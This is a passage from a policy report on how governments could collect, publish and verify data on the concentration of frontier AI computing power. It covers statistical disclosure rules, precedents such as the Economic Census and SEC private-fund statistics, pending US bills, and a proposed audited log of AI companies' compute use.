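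| Location and identifier of each site | Location | No | No | Name and municipality |
| Owner of the chips | Unclear, because an owner or a tenant might report | No | No | No, only the data centre's owner |
| Each large user and the amount it rents | No; a separate proposal covered foreign customers' large training runs | No | No | No |
| Common reporting date | Quarterly | No | No | Yearly |
| Division between training, other research and serving customers | No | Training of each model only | No | No |

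## Who could publish the figures, and whether totals would expose single firms

Officials might not be allowed to publish market shares even if they could calculate them reliably. Most of these laws protect companies' filings from disclosure, so officials see much more than the public does.

| Regime | Officials who see the filings | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, now revoked | Bureau of Industry and Security | Nothing so far |
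| EU AI Act | AI Office; national authorities on request, in less detail | No official list of models found by December 2026, though the Act requires one |
| California | Office of Emergency Services, without compute figures | Safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | State offices, with the names of large owners but no compute figures | Similar documents, and lists of large developers |
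| EU energy database | European Commission and member states | Totals and averages |
| US securities filings | SEC | Nearly everything except some contract terms |

Only two of these bodies are likely to hold compute figures they could add up. The European Commission receives an estimate of training compute for each notified model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security may still have the answers to its survey of January 2024. Both must keep each company's figures secret, but they have published totals from other confidential filings. Whether they could do the same for frontier AI depends on how much a total would reveal about individual companies.

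### When a total reveals a firm's figure

Statistical offices have long had rules, called disclosure control, to stop published totals from revealing one firm's figures. If a total covers one firm, it is that firm's figure. If it covers two, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Offices therefore usually require at least three firms in a total, according to sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for statisticians who apply these rules.

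Three contributors may still be too few to hide one firm's figure. Suppose a total is 100,000, the largest firm has 50,000, the next has 49,000, and small firms share the remaining 1,000. The second-largest firm can subtract its own 49,000 and learn that the largest firm has at most 51,000, only 2 per cent above the true figure.

The p% rule deals with this problem. Let X be the total, x₁ the largest firm's figure and x₂ the second-largest firm's. The second-largest firm can estimate the leader's figure as X − x₂. This is too high by X − x₁ − x₂, the combined figure of all the other firms. The office withholds the total if that error is less than p per cent of the leader's figure:

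X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

The rule is based on the second-largest firm because no other firm acting alone can make as close an estimate. A total that passes the test therefore protects the smaller firms too. According to sdcTools, it is essential that offices keep p secret, so the value of 15 here is only an illustration.

The five firms from the previous section, A to E, have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units of computing power, or 100 in total. If the office published the total, B could subtract its own 30 units and learn that A has at most 70. That figure is 30 units too high, which is above the limit of 6 units (15 per cent of A's 40), so the office can publish the total.

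Suppose that four firms, F, G, H and J, have 60, 35, 3 and 2 units. From the total, G could work out that F has at most 65. That estimate is off by 5 units, less than the required minimum of 9, so the office withholds the total. A researcher who had followed such a market for years could lose access to the total just as two firms pulled away from the rest.

Rising concentration does not always have this effect, as the last row of this table shows.

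| Units held by each firm | HHI | Units left after the two largest | Limit at p = 15 | Can the office publish the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 2,850 | 30 | 6 | Yes |
| 60, 35, 3, 2 | 4,838 | 5 | 9 | No |
| 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6,500 | 15 | 12 | Yes |

The most concentrated of the three markets passes the rule because its second-largest firm is small and has little of its own to subtract from the total. The rule is most likely to block publication of a total when two firms hold nearly all of the market.

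A total for frontier AI would currently pass this test easily. On Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, the three developers ranked below OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 2.81 million H100-equivalents between them. The minimum needed would be 15 per cent of OpenAI's 1.74 million, or 0.26 million. The small number of firms is therefore not in itself a reason to withhold the total.

### What rivals already know

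The p% rule assumes that each firm knows only its own figure. AI developers also know something about their rivals' figures, because analysts publish estimates and listed companies file accounts. Some statistical offices use a version of the rule that allows for such knowledge.

If Google DeepMind could estimate the other three developers' combined 2.81 million to within 10 per cent, it could work out OpenAI's figure from the total with an error of up to 0.28 million, or 16 per cent, and the office could only just publish the total. If its estimate were accurate to within 5 per cent, the maximum error would fall to 8 per cent and the office would have to withhold the total.

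As public information about some firms improves, it becomes harder to publish a total without exposing the others. sdcTools gives an extreme example with 100 firms, 99 of which are listed and publish their figures. Anyone can find the last firm's figure by subtracting the other 99 from the total. The same would happen in AI if every frontier developer but one disclosed its stock of chips to investors.

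### What the index gives away

An office might hope to avoid the problem by publishing only the HHI. For F, G, H and J the index is 4,838. If G knows that it has 35 per cent of the market, it can subtract its own contribution:

4,838 − 35² = 3,613.

If F accounted for all of this, its share would be the square root of 3,613, or about 60.1 per cent, which is the most it could be.

G can also work out the least that F could have. F, H and J hold 65 per cent together, so if F's share is x, the others have 65 − x. They add most to the index if a single firm holds all of it, which gives

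x² + (65 − x)² = 3,613,

and x is about 59.9. G now knows that F has between 59.9 and 60.1 per cent. The total alone would have told it only that F had at most 65 units. Rounding the index to 4,800 would hardly help, because G could still place F between 59.1 and 60.2 per cent.

G can do this only if it knows the total, which it needs to work out its own share. If the office withholds the total and G has an outside estimate that could be 10 per cent too high or too low, G can estimate F's figure only as between about 52 and 68 units. Publishing an index is therefore much safer if the total is withheld. However, outsiders already estimate the total for AI chips, and a better estimate would make the index more revealing.

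Concentration ratios can also expose a single firm's share. If the office publishes a two-firm ratio of 95 per cent, G can subtract its own 35 per cent to get F's exact share. A four-firm ratio covering only the five frontier developers would reveal the smallest developer's share to everyone.

### Gaps that readers can fill

Withholding one number is often not enough to keep it secret. If an office publishes a world total of 100, an American total of 85 and a European total of 9, readers can work out that the rest of the world has 6. To hide that figure, the office must also withhold one of the others. Statisticians call this secondary suppression.

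The office would have to leave blank nearly all the figures in the table of owners and users described in the previous section, because each concerns only one or two firms. It might be able to publish only the grand total and a few combined categories.

Regular publication also lets readers compare one release with the next. If a sixth developer starts to file and the other five report no change, the increase in the total is the sixth developer's figure.

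Withholding a total can itself reveal information. If readers knew that p was 15, they could infer from a withheld total that the two largest firms held more than 87 per cent of the market, provided at least three firms had filed. This is one reason for keeping p secret.

### The Economic Census

The US Economic Census has the longest record of turning firms' confidential answers into concentration figures. *US Census Firm Concentration Data, 1972-2012* (Ganapati 2021) traces the census to a 1953 law, Title 13 of the U.S. Code. The law provides for a census every five years, requires firms to answer, and requires the Census Bureau to keep each firm's record confidential.

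The Census Bureau publishes the largest firms' combined share of each industry's revenue, and an HHI for some industries, but not individual firms' revenues. ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025), a report from a technology-policy think tank, uses four-firm ratios for 889 industries in 2022. In 42 of them the four largest firms had at least 80 per cent of revenue, so high concentration does not always prevent the Bureau from publishing a ratio. The p% rule helps explain why. If four equal firms have 80 per cent of revenue and many tiny ones share the rest, 60 per cent remains after subtracting the two largest, and the rule requires only 3 per cent.

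In one of the 42 industries, which includes web search portals, the ratio rose by more than 35 percentage points in five years. This shows that the census can detect rapid concentration in technology. ITIF finds the data reassuring because the average ratio for all industries barely changed, but it also warns that a statistical industry is not the same as a market in which products compete. An average over 889 industries also provides very little information about five AI developers.

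The census would be a poor model for AI in two other ways. It covers only establishments in the United States and leaves out most that the government owns, according to the Census Bureau's *2022 Economic Census Methodology*. Its results also come out slowly. *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available* (2025) announced the 2022 tables on 24 April 2025, almost 28 months after the end of 2022. In that time, a developer that tripled its computing power every year, as OpenAI roughly did from 2023 to 2025, would have increased it almost thirteenfold.

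### The SEC's figures on private funds

The SEC publishes its quarterly statistics on private funds faster. Firms that manage at least $150 million in hedge funds and other private funds must send it a confidential report called Form PF, and its staff compile the statistics from these reports. The SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* for the first quarter of 2025 used filings received up to 13 November of that year. Crane Data, a publisher that follows money-market funds, reports that a later edition covered the third quarter with filings up to 13 March 2026, less than six months after the quarter ended.

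The statistics include concentration ratios for hedge funds. In early 2025 the top ten funds had 8.2 per cent of the industry's net assets, 36.3 per cent of its borrowing and 43.3 per cent of the value of its derivatives. The SEC ranks funds separately on each measure, so the ten may differ. Only confidential filings could have shown that the industry is much more concentrated in borrowing and derivatives, which can spread losses to others, than in net assets.

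The SEC does not name the funds, and it rounds or masks figures that might reveal a single filer's business. The smallest group it reports on is the top ten of 9,822 hedge funds. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected no more than 15 companies to file under its proposed AI rule, so a top ten for AI could include most of the industry.

Large liquidity funds, which resemble money-market funds, are a closer comparison. There are only 48 of them, run by 21 advisers. When the SEC broke down their investors into 14 categories, it masked the amounts for half of the categories. It masked none in the same table for 2,076 large hedge funds. Statistics on AI developers would probably have at least as many gaps as those on liquidity funds.

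The SEC also appears to have used secondary suppression. It reports that advisers based in the United States run 93.6 per cent of private funds' net assets, and masks the figures for both "United Kingdom" and "Other". If it had masked only one, readers could have found it by subtraction.

According to an SEC report to Congress, the agency's staff also use the filings to develop policy and to test claims about private funds. The amount of data may soon shrink, however, because in 2026 the CFTC and SEC, which share responsibility for the form, proposed raising the threshold for all filers.

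### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has already used compulsory orders to study some of the largest AI companies. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later it published the resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

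The staff described the kinds of terms in the contracts. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received from their cloud partners on those partners' services. At least one contract effectively required a developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly. Some computing discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. Cloud companies could also see sensitive financial information about developers that competed with them. Outsiders could not have confirmed most of this without the orders.

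The FTC withheld nearly everything that would help readers calculate shares. Its staff often wrote "one CSP" (cloud service provider) or "at least one partnership" instead of a name, and blacked out some passages, including part of the description of how partners share revenue. Both tables of dollar amounts rely on public reporting. They list Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic as $8 billion, and Google's in Anthropic as $2.55 billion. The entry for OpenAI's promised spending on Microsoft's cloud is only "Billions".

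The companies still had little anonymity. The study covered three partnerships, so any statement about "multiple partnerships" applied to at least two of them. A company that knew the statement did not apply to its own partnership could infer that it applied to the other two.

The FTC Act, the law behind the study, is better suited to publishing figures than the Defense Production Act. The FTC explains that section 6(f) lets it publish parts of what it collects if this serves the public interest, though it must protect trade secrets. Section 6(b) lets it order annual as well as special reports. The FTC could therefore ask developers for compute figures every year and publish a total without having to show that secrecy harmed national defence.

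### Trade secrets, security and the public interest

Companies have good reasons to keep some of these figures secret. A rival that knows how much computing went into a model can judge how efficient the developer's methods are. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback of disclosure when discussing the company's training compute. Plans are even more sensitive, because a supplier that knows how many chips a developer needs next year can charge more for them. In an industry of five firms, publishing regular figures for each could also help them match one another's investment instead of competing.

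Confidentiality can also make the data more accurate. sdcTools points out that a company that fears exposure may give inaccurate answers, even when it has to reply. Regulators can rarely check a developer's chip count against another source, so it matters a good deal that companies believe the promise of confidentiality.

The other main argument against publication is the physical security of data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm rivals. A public register with the address and computing power of every large cluster would help such an adversary choose targets. This is a strong reason to withhold the locations and sizes of individual sites, but a weak one to withhold a national total or an index, which contain no addresses.

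The public, however, has an interest in knowing who controls a technology that may affect both markets and politics. A competition authority can act on figures that only it has seen, but voters, journalists and opposition parties can act on them only if they are published.

*AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. That group could include the head of the government, which makes secrecy more worrying, because the public could not use figures that only the government sees to detect the threat. A secret register might also help the group by showing which few companies to pressure or take over. If officials stopped collecting the figures, outsiders might not notice, because no published series would end. No such series ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 order, because the government had never published any statistics.

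Filing the figures in several countries gives them some protection. The European Commission receives figures from American developers that sell in Europe, and an American president can't order the Commission to delete them. But the Commission must keep the figures confidential too, and it learns little about models that a government builds or uses privately.

Publication would not remove the danger either, since nobody could tell from an HHI whether somebody has built a secret loyalty into a model. Still, the arguments for secrecy are much stronger for site locations, future plans and exact company figures than for the number of developers, a combined total or a rough measure of concentration. The public could learn a lot from those last three without seeing the rest.

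### Between full publication and secrecy

An office could publish a band instead of an exact index. Suppose it announced only that the HHI for F, G, H and J was above the American threshold of 1,800. Outsiders would learn that the market was highly concentrated. G would learn nothing new, because it already knows that it has 35 per cent and that F has at least as much, which together add at least 2,450 to the index. However, the announcement would stay the same if the index rose from 2,000 to 6,000, so the office would need several bands to show a trend.

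Ranges for each firm could be even more useful. The office could, for example, put each developer in a class of 0.5 to 1 million, 1 to 2 million or 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents. On Epoch AI's central estimates, SpaceXAI would be in the lowest class and the other four in the middle one. Each class spans a factor of two, but the HHI for the five would still have to be between 2,000 and about 2,430. The public would get a good measure of concentration, and competitors would learn little that analysts had not already estimated. This works less well when one firm is far ahead, because that firm would be alone in the top class.

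Delaying publication protects companies in a fast-growing industry, but it also makes the statistics less useful as a warning. If a developer triples its computing power every year, a six-month-old figure is about 58 per cent of the present one, and a figure as old as the census tables is about 8 per cent. A timetable like the SEC's seems a reasonable compromise for past capacity, while plans for new capacity could stay confidential until the chips are running.

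The office could also ask firms for permission to publish. Some American statistical agencies have obtained the dominant firm's written consent and published figures they would otherwise have withheld. A developer that has already told investors or the press about its computing power would have less reason to refuse.

Legislators could see the company figures in private, as California's law already allows for AI incident reports. This would make it harder for a president or governor to hide a sudden change. But the legislators could not tell voters what they had seen. A committee controlled by the governing party also might not want to look, so opposition members would need their own right to see the figures.

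Vetted researchers could do analysis that legislators have no time for, such as comparing shares of computing power by owner with shares by user. The Census Bureau already lets approved researchers use confidential business records in secure centres and checks their results before release. Similar checks on AI data would remove a lot of detail because there are so few firms. An outside body would have to choose the researchers, because the government could otherwise turn away its critics.

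An independent statistical office could combine several of these methods. It would collect the figures and publish them on fixed dates, but would not buy AI systems or regulate their developers. The Census Bureau is only a partial model because it belongs to the Department of Commerce, as does the Bureau of Industry and Security. Title 13 protects the Census Bureau's records by limiting their use to statistics. A similar limit might make developers more willing to answer accurately, although competition authorities would then have to collect their own evidence.

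Fixed release dates would also help with the worry about a secretive government, since people would notice a missed release. The office would have to distinguish a missed release from a total withheld under the p% rule, which it could do by promising to publish the number of firms and the band for the index even when it withheld the total.

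## Proposals for fuller reporting of computing power, and how it could be checked

A statistical office of that kind would have little to publish about American developers, because no US law in force makes them report how many AI chips they own or use. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a federal regulator for frontier AI. Under one, the government would collect the names of developers' owners, and another could lead it to measure computing power. Two researchers have proposed the most detailed plan for measuring it, in which companies would log all the work their chips do.

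### The FRONTIER Act

The three bills have a similar structure, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

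The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past 36 months and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. An earlier draft used the states' test of $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax.

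The new test would fill two gaps in the state laws. It would cover most start-ups that rely on investors' money, since $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year. It would also reapply on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company would not stay exempt until the next calendar year.

Large developers would file a yearly statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement would be nearly the same as New York's, including the rules on which owners to name. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers that had filed. A developer without a current statement would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

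The statement includes no questions about chips, clusters, training compute or even development spending, although that spending determines which duties apply. The register would therefore be a national version of New York's list, with the same limits as a measure of concentration.

The Under Secretary would also have less freedom than New York's office to add questions. New York's statement must contain whatever information the office requires, while the federal bill lets the Under Secretary choose only the "form and manner" of the statement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow". The bill expressly allows extra questions in incident reports, so a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress deliberately chose not to allow them in the ownership statement.

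Another weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. A regulator may well want to lower it after Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models.

Compute figures might still reach officials indirectly. Developers may black out parts of their published reports, but they would have to send the full versions to the Under Secretary, whereas the state laws let them keep the originals. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which could examine their records and would report at least every six months. It could ask for compute figures if it needed them for its assessment. The public would probably not see these figures because, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the bill exempts assessment reports and their supporting material from freedom-of-information requests.

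The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. New York might have been unable to ask developers about computing power, with no federal question in its place. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, had already objected to a similar clause in the earlier draft. The revised bill leaves state laws in place, which is better for data on concentration.

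### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would therefore have a record of applicants and their models, but a developer that never released its best model might not appear in it. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent verification organisations for testing.

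The SAFE AI Act could produce much better data. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally, so officials could learn about models that the MONITOR Act might miss.

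Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, could make companies set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious input. If a company were limited to 10^28 operations of research a year, for example, CAISI would need to know the company's total across all its sites, including rented ones. Even the 2023 order did not require companies to report this total.

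But CAISI would not have to use this power. Hashim and colleagues mention no register of clusters or owners in the draft, and no plan to publish compute figures. Most of the bill's measures would also not start for 18 months. A company that tripled its computing power every year would have about five times as much by then.

All three proposals are some way from becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one that currently has support from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican supporter. The White House's "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could also check compute figures if asked.

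### Reporting on AI that develops AI

Several other proposals concern the use of AI to develop more advanced AI. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. Its sponsors were responding to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted a way to deliberately slow automated AI development.

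In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). This could show whether one developer had automated much more of its research than the others, which a count of chips would not show. The disclosure would be more useful if companies also reported how many chips the research used, because a company whose agents write all its code on 10,000 chips may threaten its rivals less than one whose agents write half its code on a million.

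Some proposals would directly require figures on computing. The think tank IFP suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing and staff to other work, such as serving customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requirements for how American developers divide their computing. Enforcing either plan would require measuring what the chips are doing, a problem Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen tried to solve.

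### A log of every workload

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to verify that AI companies have slowed down. A company would log all the computing it uses, add it up by purpose, publish the totals and have an outside auditor verify them.

Each log entry records the number of chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also records its code, its data and any further jobs it started. An entry for answering customers' questions records the model, the amount of text and whether the company will use the results in training.

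Each company converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes its conversion ratios. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the work into categories. The shares in this example are invented.

| Purpose | What it includes | Example share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Use of the company's models through apps and other software | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | Answers that the company trains on or rewrites for training | 2% |
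| Safeguards | Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research and development | Training, experiments, data generation and internal use of models for these purposes | 64% |
| Other research and development | Research that does little to make models more capable | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new machines not yet in use | 7% |

Work that improves a model's capabilities counts as capabilities research even if it also makes the model safer. In this example, capabilities research and the customer answers that feed into training together take 66 per cent of the computing. In a second invented example, where the company has agreed to slow down, capabilities research falls to 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent.

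Dean and Larsen admit that no precise definition separates the two kinds of research. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot make its models much more capable with work it has classified as the other kind.

They suggest publishing the shares every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the category of other research. The company would draw these at random, and a project with twice as much computing would be twice as likely to appear. This method of sampling is good at finding large errors. If a tenth of the computing in the category really belonged under capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects would be a misplaced one is

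1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent.

If only 1 per cent were misplaced, the chance of detection would be 26 per cent in any one report but over 99.9 per cent in a year of 26 reports. The calculation assumes that the draw is honest and that readers would recognise a misplaced project from its description.

Inspectors could also pick out the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether those are capabilities research, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests. That would be quicker than reading every entry, and very large jobs matter most for the totals.

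### How far to trust the log

A company that had promised to slow down would have strong reasons to misreport. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand this pressure, but that with additional auditing measures the error could be about 6 per cent. This estimate assumes a much more thorough audit than a check of the company's own records, and a trial at a real company might give a different figure.

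If the 6 per cent means six percentage points of all the company's computing, it matters more for small shares than for large ones. A reported 66 per cent could mean 60 to 72 per cent, while a reported 20 per cent could mean 14 to 26, where the highest possible share for capabilities research is almost twice the lowest.

The scheme also has to deal with dishonest executives, staff who classify their work too generously, and groups of employees who hide things from their leaders. Dean and Larsen therefore want a false report to have legal consequences. They would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. SB 53 forbids large developers to make misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so a company that promised accurate compute reports in its framework could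 face legal consequences for false ones. A chief executive who was liable for the figures would also have a reason to check them before publication.

### From shares to sizes

The published percentages alone would not show concentration, because each is a share of one company's computing. A developer with 10,000 chips and another with a million could publish identical tables. But each company must total its chip-hours to calculate the percentages, so a regulator would only have to ask for that total as well.

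Suppose company K uses a million H100-equivalents and company L uses half a million. Over two weeks, or 336 hours, K has 336 million chip-hours to account for and L has 168 million. K uses 30 per cent of its computing for capabilities research and L uses 80 per cent.

| | K | L | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | 336 million chip-hours (67%) | 168 million (33%) | 5,556 |
| Capabilities research | 101 million chip-hours (43%) | 134 million (57%) | 5,102 |

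K is twice as large, but L does more of the work that leads to better models. Anyone worried about one company pulling far ahead would want both rows. Companies' accounts are only a rough substitute.

The log has other advantages over the filings described earlier. It includes idle chips, so a company could not appear small because it had not switched on its new machines. It covers work on unreleased models, and all companies could use the same reporting periods. It also assigns rented chips to the company that uses them, but it would not show who owns them, so an analyst studying ownership would still need reports from the cloud companies.

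### Checking filings against sales, electricity and bills

A regulator should be able to check one company's count against other sources. Epoch AI estimates chip sales, ownership and use separately. If chip manufacturers, owners and users all filed reports, regulators could compare the three figures for individual companies.

They could begin with sales:

chips at the end of the year = chips at the start + purchases − chips sold or scrapped

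If an owner started the year with 400,000 chips, bought 150,000 and scrapped 30,000, it should have 520,000 at the end. If it reports 450,000, officials can ask about the other 70,000, which may still be in a warehouse waiting to be installed. If companies also reported the hardware they sell or scrap, as MIRI suggests, officials would know how many chips to subtract.

Only a few companies design or manufacture most of the world's AI chips, so officials would not have to question many suppliers. Google designs its own chips, however, so officials would need records from the companies that manufacture them.

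Electricity provides a check on each site. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 H100s running at full power for a 30-day month use at most

50,000 × 1.4 kilowatts × 720 hours ≈ 50,000 megawatt-hours.

If the utility has billed the site for 80,000 megawatt-hours, the reported chips cannot account for all of it. The difference would be enough to power almost 30,000 more H100s, though other equipment might have used it. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so a small bill does not prove that a site has few chips.

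For rented chips, officials could compare the cloud company's bill with its customer's log. A customer that rents 100,000 chips for a month should log about 72 million chip-hours, including idle time. If it is billed for 72 million but has logged 50 million, one of the records is wrong or the two companies are counting different things. The cloud company wants payment for every hour and the customer does not want to pay for hours it did not get, so if their figures agree, they are probably right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the cloud company owns part of the customer, and the check does not work when both belong to the same group, as Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind do.

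Cloud companies could probably also detect when a customer splits up its work to avoid regulation, as Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*.

| Second source | Who has it | What it can reveal | Innocent reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to each buyer | Chip designers and manufacturers | Chips that an owner has not reported | Delays in installation, resale, broken chips |
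| Electricity bills | Utilities and site operators | Sites with more chips than reported | Cooling, other equipment, different types of chip |
| Cloud bills | Cloud companies and their tenants | Rented chips missing from either company's report | Different billing periods or rules for idle time |

Sales records are the most useful of these for finding an entire unreported site, because officials have to know that a site exists before they can ask for its electricity bill. Only the workload log shows whether a company used its chips for research or for customers, but officials can still learn a lot about concentration from the amount of computing power alone.

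Such checks need rules for counting compute as well as access to records. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes. They want standards that leave little room for gaming, work the same way across companies and countries, and do not discourage developers from reducing risks. A law that counted safety testing toward a model's training compute would discourage that testing, because a developer near the law's compute threshold could stay under it by testing less.

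The American government could try some of these proposals in a new survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. If the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers, it could check their answers against each other.

### Objections

Cost was one of the industry's main complaints about the Bureau's proposed rule in 2024. A log of every workload, sorted by purpose and audited every two weeks, would surely cost more than that rule's quarterly reports. Companies already have some of the data. Cloud companies need to know how long each customer has used their chips, and a developer running thousands of jobs on a shared cluster almost certainly records who started them. Sorting the jobs by purpose would be the expensive part. A government that only wanted to measure concentration could skip the sorting and ask each quarter for the number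 of chips of each type, their sites and their largest users.

New rules can also protect established companies, because a small rival has to pay for much the same lawyers and accountants. The July version of the FRONTIER Act limits this problem through its spending test. A company that had spent just $1 billion over three years would average $333 million a year. If compliance cost $5 million annually, it would take up 1.5 per cent of that company's development spending, compared with 0.15 per cent for a company that had spent $10 billion. The extra burden is very unlikely to decide whether the smaller company survives. The objection is stronger against the MONITOR Act, because a newcomer cannot sell its model while it waits for approval, whereas one that has to report its chips can carry on as before.

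Companies would worry more about secrecy. If the share of a developer's computing power used for capabilities research jumped from 50 to 70 per cent, its rivals could guess that it had started a large training run. Dean and Larsen's scheme reveals what a company is doing while hiding its size. Size matters more for measuring concentration, which does not require a current breakdown. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish them later, using the methods in the previous section to protect individual companies.

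Competition law raises a harder problem, because rivals that exchange capacity figures can use them to limit investment together. Companies avoid such an exchange if each files separately with a government office or an auditor that does not pass the figures on. They are also legally safer if a statute requires the report than if they agree among themselves to publish it.

But regular public reports on each company would still let rivals watch one another closely. People who want to slow AI development regard this as a benefit, because no company will slow down unless it can see that the others have. A competition authority could see the same reports as a way for companies to enforce a cartel. Which concern should take priority depends on whether the government has decided that development should slow. If it only wants to know how concentrated the industry is, it doesn't need to show companies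 their rivals' recent activity.

A government could misuse the figures or the powers that come with them. The AI Futures Project compares limits on computing power with a system in which officials judge how risky each company's work is. It thinks the second system would be ideal if officials ran it well, but more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence, because judgments of risk are subjective. A chip count leaves less room for favouritism. If officials accused a company of hiding 70,000 chips, its lawyers could answer with purchase records, electricity bills and invoices, which a judge could check.
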